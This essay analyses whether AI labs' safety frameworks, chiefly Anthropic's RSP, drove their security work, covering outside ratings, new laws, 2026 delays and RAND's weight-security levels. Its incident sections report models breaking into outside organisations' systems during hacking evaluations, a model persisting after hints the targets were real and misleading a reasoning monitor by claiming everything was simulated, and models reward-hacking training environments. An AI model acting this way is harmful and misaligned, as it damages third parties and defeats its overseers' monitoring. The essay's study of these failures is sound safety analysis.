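| Future of Life Institute, overall, July 2026 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Grade for safety framework, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | B- | C+ | C |
| Company's own view of how far it had implemented its framework, 2026 | Substantially | In progress | Fully |
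| AI Lab Watch, preparation for extreme security, July 2025 | 3% | 0% | 5% |

The overall scores barely changed in seven months. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, just past the boundary at 2.3. Each expert decides how to weigh the indicators, and one was new to the panel, so small changes probably mean little.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose between the two editions, even though the company had dropped its commitment to pause in that time. The reviewers criticised that decision and recommended reversing it. They presumably thought other parts of the new policy, such as the commitment to outside review, made up for it. The grade therefore does not measure how strongly a framework forces a company to act.

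The institute looks at how companies assess the cyber risks of their models rather than measuring weight security, because companies disclose so little about their spending on it. The closest indicator covers "risk treatment", which includes both containment and safeguards on released models. The institute also says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

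A company's report of its own progress can diverge widely from an outside grade. Google DeepMind claimed full implementation and got the lowest framework grade of the three. Both the claim and the grade could be right, because a less demanding framework is easier to implement. Google DeepMind also limited its claim to the measures required by "the risks we have detected", so the claim doesn't cover protections for thresholds it has not reached. Anthropic chose "substantially implemented", but its published answer doesn't identify the unfinished parts, which the question asked for.

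AI Lab Watch scored security directly and put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Anthropic, but security made up only 12% of the overall score. Anthropic had the highest overall score of any company, 27%, and its 3% for security contributed only about a third of a point (0.12 × 3) to that total. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that Anthropic had good security, but the security rating implied that no leading company was close to ready for the most capable attackers.

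SaferAI, a non-profit that studies the management of AI risks, focuses on what companies have promised. In a December 2025 SaferAI paper, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored only a little over 50%. The scores cover only the text of the policies, so a company could raise its score by promising better security before hiring anyone to provide it. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

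The ratings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its framework grades, though the Institute's own experts did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's records of the companies' safety research. Agreement between the ratings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Some scores reward disclosure itself. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, gives Anthropic a point for naming the program it uses to collect web pages. Disclosure is useful, but a company can gain such points without improving its protections. The institute's July edition also missed important evidence on protection because it covered only what was available by 3 June. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, and Anthropic disclosed the gap in its contractor safeguards in August.

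### What the law makes visible

California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers' statements about security more credible, because a company may be breaking the law if it doesn't use a control listed in a framework that the law requires it to follow. If the control were only in a voluntary policy, the company would mainly risk embarrassment. OpenAI's description of its encryption, joint approval and isolated systems comes from a framework that the law requires it to follow.

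The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety and security measures with what companies were already doing in July 2025. This can serve as a baseline. If a company was already following a measure then, the Code can't be the sole reason it follows it now, though the company may have adopted the measure because it expected the Code.

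Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check whether the egress limits work, which outsiders can't do now. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy. The first audits will also come almost three years after Anthropic activated ASL-3, so they will probably be more useful for checking current controls than for explaining hiring decisions made in 2024.

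Until then, much of the system remains voluntary. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the July index that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

The new laws make developers' practices easier to see, but they also make it harder to tell how much those practices result from the companies' own frameworks. The institute notes that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. On its transparency page, Anthropic lists its RSP alongside the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to comply with California's law. It also says that the security requirements of the voluntary frameworks it follows overlap considerably.

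Anthropic's three newer controls appear in a report from February 2026, the same month Anthropic rewrote the RSP and dated a version of its compliance framework. The new RSP, the compliance framework or the rising value of the weights could have prompted them. Once the law requires a framework, nobody can credit later improvements to voluntary policy alone. The controls and classifiers of May 2025 are better evidence of voluntary policy's effect because Anthropic had them in place four months before California passed its law, although the EU had already adopted its AI Act in 2024.

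## Incidents and delayed releases as rival causes of security work

Companies also improve their security in response to incidents. If incidents explain most of the protective work at AI developers, their frameworks matter much less than Anthropic says. The summer of 2026 is a good test because several developers learned that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers, and some stopped work to fix the problem.

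### The break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion about a week earlier. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by other developers over the next two months. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged in early August that its Muse model had hacked another company. In September, and only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

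All of Anthropic's cases happened during tests of hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find information hidden in a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an evaluation partner's setup had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is normal in these tests because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

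Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, but changed its view after further study. It now thinks the models were too prone to mistake the real internet for a simulation and to do harm in order to finish a task. Researchers replayed parts of the most serious case with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the break-ins, but the model would still have been reckless.

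Anthropic had missed these cases for months. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. The earliest case Anthropic had reported to Congress dated from April. According to the letter, nothing in the company's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Anthropic also found a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

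So Anthropic started looking because a competitor had had an accident. Its RSP had been in force for almost three years by then.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape from a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its high-risk internal tests to better-isolated systems and asked partners to check the isolation before every evaluation. By the end of August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

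Anthropic says the cases showed that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Some of the layers it added were simple. Staff now check that a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) is sealed, and the prompt lists the systems that are off limits to the model. Anthropic could have taken both steps years earlier, but it took them within weeks of finding the break-ins, so the break-ins are by far the best explanation for the timing.

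OpenAI's pauses in August, which covered some of its reinforcement learning as well as work on Astra, are harder to attribute because the company had two reasons for them, the Hugging Face break-in and the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level.

### The engineers who moved in April

Anthropic also announced on 31 August that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The break-ins can't have been the reason, because nobody at the company knew about them until late July. Anthropic says the effort began in early April and that most teams had finished by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* mistakenly presented the move as part of the response to the break-ins, which took up most of the announcement.

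By Anthropic's account, the RSP doesn't seem to have been the reason for the security work either. The company says its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Valuable weights and company growth would both have been reasons to improve security even without a framework. But under the RSP, Anthropic did have to maintain ASL-3 security as its models became more attractive to thieves, so the policy may have contributed in a way the company didn't mention.

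The way Anthropic ran the effort is harder to reconcile with its claim about public commitments. Everyone worked towards a single goal, which took priority over research where necessary. Product teams paused most new features, and researchers rotated out of model training to help. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, much as a stop condition is supposed to require, but managers imposed this rule privately and announced it almost five months later. A firm internal order was evidently enough to coordinate many departments, though it may have been easier to give and obey at a company that had already reorganised once for ASL-3.

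In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments after failures that were confined to the company. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written-out reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Models were also finding ways to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks, faster than staff could repair the environments. In February, the company had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview for a related reason. The freeze lasted about a month, during which Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems.

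These faults would probably have stayed private if the later break-ins hadn't led Anthropic to explain itself. This makes it hard to credit a framework with early work, because a safeguard that looks like foresight may have been a response to a near miss that outsiders never heard about. Undisclosed near misses may also have contributed to the ASL-3 preparations in 2024 and 2025, although no public evidence suggests they did.

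### A gap between the rules

Anthropic writes that its spring efforts missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

The ASL-3 standards would not have filled this gap because they cover misuse and theft, whereas these models attacked strangers while Anthropic's partner was testing them. Anthropic does assess the danger from misaligned models in its Risk Reports, but a company can rate a risk correctly and still leave a connection open. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings from very low to low, The Next Web reported.

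OpenAI's framework came closer because it has a clause on harmful behaviour by High-rated models that staff widely use. OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Either OpenAI didn't think the clause applied to agents in an evaluation, or it applied the clause and the safeguards failed. The second possibility would be more worrying than the first, which would be a fault in the drafting.

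Frameworks may add to this kind of exposure. A company that ties its safeguards to dangerous capabilities has to test its models with the safeguards off to find out whether they have those capabilities. OpenAI's rules for cybersecurity depend on such tests. Companies still need to run them, because otherwise they will release models without knowing what the models can do, but a framework that calls for the tests should also cover where they take place.

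The gap also allows a comparison, within one company, between protections that the RSP names and similar ones it leaves out. By early summer, Anthropic had set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which helps protect the weights. The partner's test environments, which didn't hold the weights, were open to the internet. This is roughly what one would expect if a framework shifted a company's attention towards the protections it names.

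However, commercial motives predict the same pattern, because weights are a far more attractive target for thieves than a test environment. The partner also ran its own systems, which made its mistakes harder for Anthropic to prevent. Being on the list doesn't guarantee coverage either. For example, Anthropic's biology classifiers, the best-known product of its policy, were off for its contractors for eleven months.

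### Holding models back

A company gives up more by delaying a model than by pausing a test. If Anthropic and OpenAI delay models only when a rule forces them to, the loss of a stop condition should matter a lot.

Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June 2026 while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks. It removed its stop condition on 24 February, so none was in force for most of the delay. The rule that triggers ASL-3 misuse safeguards wouldn't have required the delay either, because it doesn't cover cyberattacks. There was also no known break-in to react to, because the January case didn't become known until August. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic's leaders thought the models were dangerous.

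OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra has too many possible causes to be attributed to any one of them. KTVU reported that OpenAI stopped the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had rated the earlier Astra model Critical four weeks before, so its framework required the delay if it judged the new model's safeguards insufficient. But the company had also spent two months dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, and it would have had good commercial reasons not to sell customers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

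At the end of November, Anthropic announced three separate delays, which some reports conflated. It postponed pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training before a model learns to act as an assistant, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of some newer models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passages on release and internal use but describes the six weeks as a delay to the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay.

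The training delay is the closest thing to the stop condition in the old RSP. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic decided that the next generation of models would need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic published the standard in the old RSP, but this time it set the standard privately and will decide for itself when it has met it.

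Amodei says no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, led to the delay. The dates partly support him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports rumours the weekend before the announcement that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. She also reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, a few days after a coalition had declared the company unsafe. None of this can explain the decision, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its stock-market filing of 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The criticism might explain why Amodei emphasised the decision so much a month later.

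The summer's break-ins are harder to rule out as a cause. Amodei's statement most naturally means that nothing new had happened, which could be true even if earlier incidents had made Anthropic's leaders much more willing to accept a delay. In August Anthropic wrote that the July cases had made better cybersecurity more urgent than it had believed and that it was redoubling its efforts. It later said that they had changed its view of how severe such failures could be. Amodei (2026) first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had come to this view "over the last few months", and his first reason was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer.

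According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The dozens who moved in the autumn did so indefinitely, a more serious commitment than the April move, in which most of the engineers came from product work and were due to return to it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

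### Was the sacrifice real?

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches is unimpressed because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell.

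Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also described the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as a sign of responsibility, which makes it more credible that the delay had a downside for the company. But the filing doesn't show how early the work would have begun otherwise, or whether the computers sat idle during the delay.

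Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay cost nothing. Index funds had to buy the stock by that day's close because it was joining a set of global indexes, and investors had known about the training delay since October.

The table compares these actions with the frameworks. "Allowed" means the company could take the step but did not have to. The last column is an inference from the published rules, since neither company has explained each decision in those terms.

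| Action | Date | Reason the company gave | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos-class models from general release | February to June 2026 | Safeguards against cyberattacks were too weak | Allowed |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers | From early April 2026 | Its exposure was growing faster than its defences | It required protection against theft but didn't address staffing |
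| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | April 2026, for about a month | Faults were outpacing repairs | Not addressed |
| Anthropic pauses outside cyber evaluations | After the July 2026 disclosure | It had relied on one layer of defence | Not addressed |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | The same period, for several weeks | It needed better monitoring | Allowed |
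| OpenAI pauses work on Astra that falls short of new requirements | From 7 August 2026 | Possible Critical capability and the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, at least in part |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | Yes, if OpenAI judged the safeguards insufficient |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | It wanted better security and alignment | Allowed, though the old stop condition might have required it |
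| Anthropic pauses general release of some newer models | Announced 30 November 2026 | Its misuse classifiers weren't good enough | Possibly, if they fell short on chemical or biological weapons |

Most of Anthropic's delays in 2026 were voluntary, which fits the view of the commenter on Karnofsky's essay who thought an AI company would pause only if it wanted to anyway. But a binding rule might still have helped. Anthropic left its hacking tests poorly isolated for at least six months, and a rule requiring proof of isolation before each test might have exposed the fault without a break-in.

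Amodei still seems to believe that stop conditions encourage safety work. Johnson reports him saying that the government could slow AI development by limiting the computing power used for AI research, or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until the matching safeguards exist. He prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He made this argument for a stop condition nine months after Anthropic dropped its own, although a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

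### Did the frameworks make a fast response possible?

A defender of frameworks could reply that an incident only gives a company a reason to act. To act quickly, the company also needs trained people, working tools and a procedure for stopping things. The RSP may already have put these in place, in which case work done in 2024 deserves some of the credit for the company's response in August 2026.

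There is some evidence for this. Anthropic built and deployed its new classifier about five weeks after it began reviewing its records. It already had classifiers that interrupt a model mid-answer, including some for cyberattacks. Anthropic tested its safeguards against the three cases from July and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all of them. Its search of 481 million past records also borrowed the two-stage design of its newer misuse safeguards. A quick check passed about 2% of the records to Claude for a closer look.

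But a rich company with many machine-learning engineers might have built a classifier in five weeks without any policy. The older tools also might not always have worked. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and in tests it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

Company records could show which account is right. If the engineers who built the August classifier had joined to work on ASL-3, and had reused ASL-3 code, the policy would deserve part of the credit. A written procedure for halting evaluations, dated before July and citing the RSP, would be stronger evidence. For the April effort, the planning documents matter most. Anthropic had published its first Frontier Safety Roadmap only weeks earlier, and says it publishes the roadmap partly because many of the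 goals need large efforts across departments. If the documents show that managers used those goals to decide what each team had to finish, the public commitment contributed to the April effort.

Comparing companies would help less. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins a week after it began looking, while Google disclosed its own about four months after they happened, and the date Google first knew of them isn't public. Both companies have frameworks, so having one doesn't determine how fast a company responds.

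METR is well placed to look for such records. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the break-ins initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture have also placed evaluators inside the company. In early December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such evaluators were not getting the full employee-like access that companies had promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Hiring requests from 2024 are probably less sensitive than training methods, so the restricted access may not be much of an obstacle. However, METR came up with the idea of these frameworks, so it would not be a disinterested judge of whether they had helped.

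## How long high-assurance security takes to build

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a new classifier in about five weeks. No company could build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip that fast. Developers can do quick work after an incident, but they have to start projects that take years before the need arises. A safety framework should therefore be most useful for slow projects, though Anthropic's policy seems to have worked worst on them.

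### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
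|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access controls on sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies of the weights, joint approval, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
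| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption of weights while in use, integrity tests for employees |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states make a top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

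A company can reach the first two levels mostly with commercial products and good habits. At SL3, it has to assume that the attacker may already be inside. At SL4, it can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for its most important protections, because a state may know of many flaws that nobody else has found. For example, a hacker who controls a server can change a software limit on outgoing data, but can't exceed a cable's physical capacity. RAND also recommends independent layers of defence in case some fail: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

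RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Several SL5 measures did not yet exist in usable form. But RAND left out measures that required novel research or might prove infeasible, so it apparently saw SL5 mainly as a very large engineering project.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

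### Chips, buildings and people

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working out what SL5 would require. About 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, contribute to its technical work. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the measures that take years to prepare. These are meant to defend against an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

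Chips are one part of high-assurance security that takes a long time to build. The processors that run a model would have to keep its weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, even if an attacker controlled the computer around it. Chip designers have to include this protection before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, so a customer who asks for it afterward has to wait for a later chip. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host computer's processor for part of this protection.

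Builders also need to plan for high-assurance security from the start. Model weights would sit in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, in windowless rooms built to the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. Shielding would stop anyone outside from reading the equipment's electromagnetic signals.

Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because staff would have to test and sign all code first. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

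Vetting staff is also slow, and a company may not be able to do it well enough alone. Under the draft, only staff with the highest clearance could enter the secure rooms unescorted, and only in groups of at least two. Private employers can check only the sources the law lets them see. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether those checks would be enough against a foreign intelligence service, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new legal powers.

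In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead researcher, Sella Nevo, argues that nobody is likely to build a data centre this secure without government support. He proposes that US agencies start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale, government-owned centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars.

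### How many years?

RAND says only that some of the work "may require years". Nevo wrote in 2025 that the US would be years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its national security suddenly depended on it. He proposed a government sprint of two to three years. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

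The SL5 Task Force aims to give AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with the ability to activate it within six months of deciding to. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their levels.

Even SL5 protection for weights would leave other secrets vulnerable to theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, points out that an employee can pass on some valuable techniques in a brief conversation. It defines five further levels for protecting such knowledge. A shielded building does little to stop a researcher from talking, which makes vetting more important.

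### When to start

Suppose a company needs 36 months to build a protection, and the dangerous capability that requires it will arrive in 24 months. The company should have started 12 months ago. If it starts today, it will have to spend a year either holding the model back or running it without the protection.

Now suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in 24, 40, 56 or 72 months. A manager who plans for the average of 48 months will conclude that there are 12 months to spare and wait that long before starting.

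| Arrival of the capability | Delay in protection if work starts today | Delay if work starts in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40 months | None | 8 months |
| 56 months | None | None |
| 72 months | None | None |
| Average | 3 months | 8 months |

Waiting raises the chance of being late from one in four to one in two, and the average delay from three months to eight. Finishing early in the other cases doesn't make up for this, because a model that arrives before the building is ready still lacks its protection in the meantime. The company therefore has to set its start date by the early end of the range, and start even earlier if construction might overrun.

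Real estimates leave even less time. In February 2026, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, or by February 2028. If the Task Force creates the option of SL5 at the end of 2028 and activation takes six months, the protection will be ready in mid-2029, about 16 months after that date. If the forum post's five-year estimate is right, a company that started work when the RSP took effect in September 2023 would finish in September 2028.

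### The case for committing years ahead

Long lead times are the best argument for an early commitment. A company that waits until its tests show a dangerous capability can still speed up its software work, but not the production of a chip already at the factory. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next. If they may need several levels within a few years, though, it advises them to start the slow parts of the higher levels in parallel.

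A stated requirement also gives managers a reason to spend the money before it brings any benefit. A shielded building would be hard to justify to a finance director when the model hasn't been trained, the attack may never come, and no customer has asked for the building. The request is much easier to justify if company policy says that the model can't run without it.

Companies are likely to spend too little on security without such pressure. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a war. The flaw doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

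But these are the projects for which a voluntary rule is least likely to be enough. In the earlier worked example, a $30 million early start paid off only if management was about 94% likely to enforce the rule. Few employees would think enforcement that likely when the company could rewrite the rule at any time before the building was finished. A law or government funding could do more than another promise to make an early start worthwhile.

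### Karnofsky's case against

People at Anthropic generally took a commitment in the old RSP to mean that its higher thresholds would require protection against state attackers. Anthropic says it knew it might not be able to provide this protection alone, and hoped that by the time it reached those thresholds, governments would see the danger and coordinate with it.

Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that from the start he thought securing model weights against states would be unachievable if transformative AI arrived very soon. He supported asking for it anyway. He expected companies to object to requirements they couldn't meet, and thought it useful to agree on the goal, start work and "figure something out" later if regulation didn't come.

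It didn't come, and by 2026 he saw only two ways to meet the requirement on the leadership's timetable. Anthropic could pause development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for instance by releasing models only in very limited settings. He didn't think it would be a good idea for Anthropic to do either alone.

The requirement didn't create urgency either. It was meant to make the company prepare, but the deadline was distant enough that staff could always hope slow progress in AI or a pause imposed by regulators would spare them from it. The requirement also put pressure on the company's risk assessments.

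This is the best evidence against long-range commitments, but it comes from a poor test of them. Anthropic never fully described the ASL-4 protections, so nobody knew what buildings or chip features to order. The deadline was also only two years away partly because of the late start. An engineer told in 2026 that a five-year job is due in 2028 will rightly call it impossible, but might have answered differently in 2023. Even with an earlier start, the job would probably have needed government help that Anthropic couldn't count on.

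### Was state-proof security ever achievable?

In his comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argues that attackers have had the advantage in cybersecurity for decades and that practically no large IT project has managed to keep states out. He had made this point to Anthropic employees, who he says told him he lacked the experience to judge.

Another commenter was less pessimistic, arguing that the US government was using Claude to process classified information, so the servers it ran on had to be fairly secure and could perhaps protect the weights too. One reply agreed that the government's copy was probably reasonably safe, but pointed out that other copies sat in data centres connected to the internet. Removing those would mean closing the consumer product, which the person replying guessed would lose the company 99% of its income.

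The more optimistic commenter then suggested that the company protect only the advanced models it used for its own AI research. The other side replied that this wasn't currently feasible without building infrastructure that would halt frontier training for months, if not years. By then the two sides were arguing more about what the company would have to give up for such security than about whether it was possible.

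The Task Force's plan resembles the narrower one. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which would get more of its value from using its best models internally rather than selling access to them. Such a company would give up less by cutting those models off from the internet than Anthropic would today.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all state attacks alike. RAND said that SL5 was impossible in 2024, but it didn't say that about SL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by states. Anthropic quotes the SL5 verdict to illustrate how hard its old requirements might have been, but it now recommends roughly SL4 to the industry for the threshold on novel weapons. RAND's verdict therefore shows only that ASL-4 was impossible under its strictest reading.

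Habryka also claims that the promise misled other people in their planning, including those who told him that China couldn't steal the weights. He later clarified that he meant leaders in the effective altruism movement and AI safety researchers, including some at AI companies, and that hardly anyone in computer security was badly misled. He thinks some of these leaders and researchers would have changed their strategies if everyone had known how drastic the necessary measures were.

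The commenter who never heard the RSP mentioned in discussions of SL5 thinks people became interested in SL5 because of RAND's report and essays predicting that the government would push for classified AI development. The commenter agrees with Habryka that the goal was impractical and that Anthropic was foolish to commit to it.

The evidence that anyone made worse plans because of the promise is therefore weak, and rests mostly on one critic's memory of private conversations. But any promise with a distant deadline carries this danger, because outsiders can rely on it for years before anyone can show that the company has failed to keep it. If Anthropic had published yearly progress towards ASL-4 security, Habryka could have pointed to the lack of progress instead of arguing about credentials.

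### Committing to the slow parts

A company could instead commit to specific components that take a long time to prepare, without promising to reach SL5 by the time a threshold is reached. The Task Force's approach is similar. If a protection that takes 36 months can be split into 30 months of preparation and six months of activation, the company can start preparing now and put off the most disruptive changes until it has better evidence.

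Here are four commitments that a company could make on this basis.

| Component | Possible commitment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ask for memory isolation and encrypted connections in new supply contracts | Suppliers may refuse, or the features may have flaws |
| Buildings | Build one shielded site that can run a finished model | The site may be unsuitable for training |
| Staff | Vet everyone who will handle the weights before the site opens | Private checks may miss a trained spy |
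| Research tools | Let researchers work with the weights only through software that prevents copying | The tools may slow research too much |

These commitments come closer to Karnofsky's "ambitious but achievable" standard than a promise to stop every state from stealing model weights. Engineers can start on each of them this year, and an auditor can check whether a contract or a building exists. Most would be useful even if no model reached the feared threshold. For example, chips that keep weights encrypted make theft harder for criminals as well as for states. Unlike Anthropic's "moonshot" security projects, they don't depend on finding unconventional solutions.

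Karnofsky might still object, because he thinks detailed lists of protections make sense where people understand the problem fairly well, as they do for ASL-3, and that much less is clear about the higher levels. Disagreement among RAND's experts lends this view some support. Some thought that limits on outgoing data, the most prominent of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, were extremely useful and would cause little loss of productivity, while others thought they were both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. A company that commits to components years ahead will probably buy some of the wrong ones. It can limit the waste by starting with components that would be useful under several possible standards, and by building a pilot site before a full-scale one.

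A more serious problem is that one missing component can leave a company insecure. RAND warns that strong protection against hackers doesn't make up for weak protection against bribery or a physical break-in. A company could keep every promise in the table and still have its weights stolen from a forgotten copy on an ordinary server. It should therefore say which attackers it still couldn't stop, so that nobody mistakes partial progress for SL5.

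The company would also have to decide to activate the protections six months before it needed them. Activation would certainly be disruptive, and the company's test results might still be ambiguous. If it waited too long, thieves could copy the weights before it moved them into the secure building. Committing to components therefore solves much of the lead-time problem but leaves the company free to put off the most expensive decision.

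It is unclear whether safety frameworks have brought any of this slow work forward. The Task Force began while Anthropic's policy still contained the higher requirements, and the acknowledgments in its draft list several Anthropic employees, including Jason Clinton. But they also list OpenAI's security chief, even though OpenAI's High standard doesn't specify which attackers to stop. Giving advice also costs much less than ordering chips. Supply contracts from 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence, especially if they showed that Anthropic had asked for security features that buyers without such requirements had not.

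## Published roadmaps without a stop condition

Anthropic replaced its stop condition with eight goals with target dates, which it set on 19 February 2026 and published five days later in its first Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses a goal, but it hopes the public goals will act as a "forcing function". The change is therefore a rough test of whether public goals can push a developer as effectively as a threat to hold back its models.

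The test is rough because a lot else changed in 2026. Anthropic grew, its models became better at engineering, it reassigned about 150 engineers in April, and it learned of the break-ins in July. It also kept ASL-3 as a minimum, so the old regime only partly ended.

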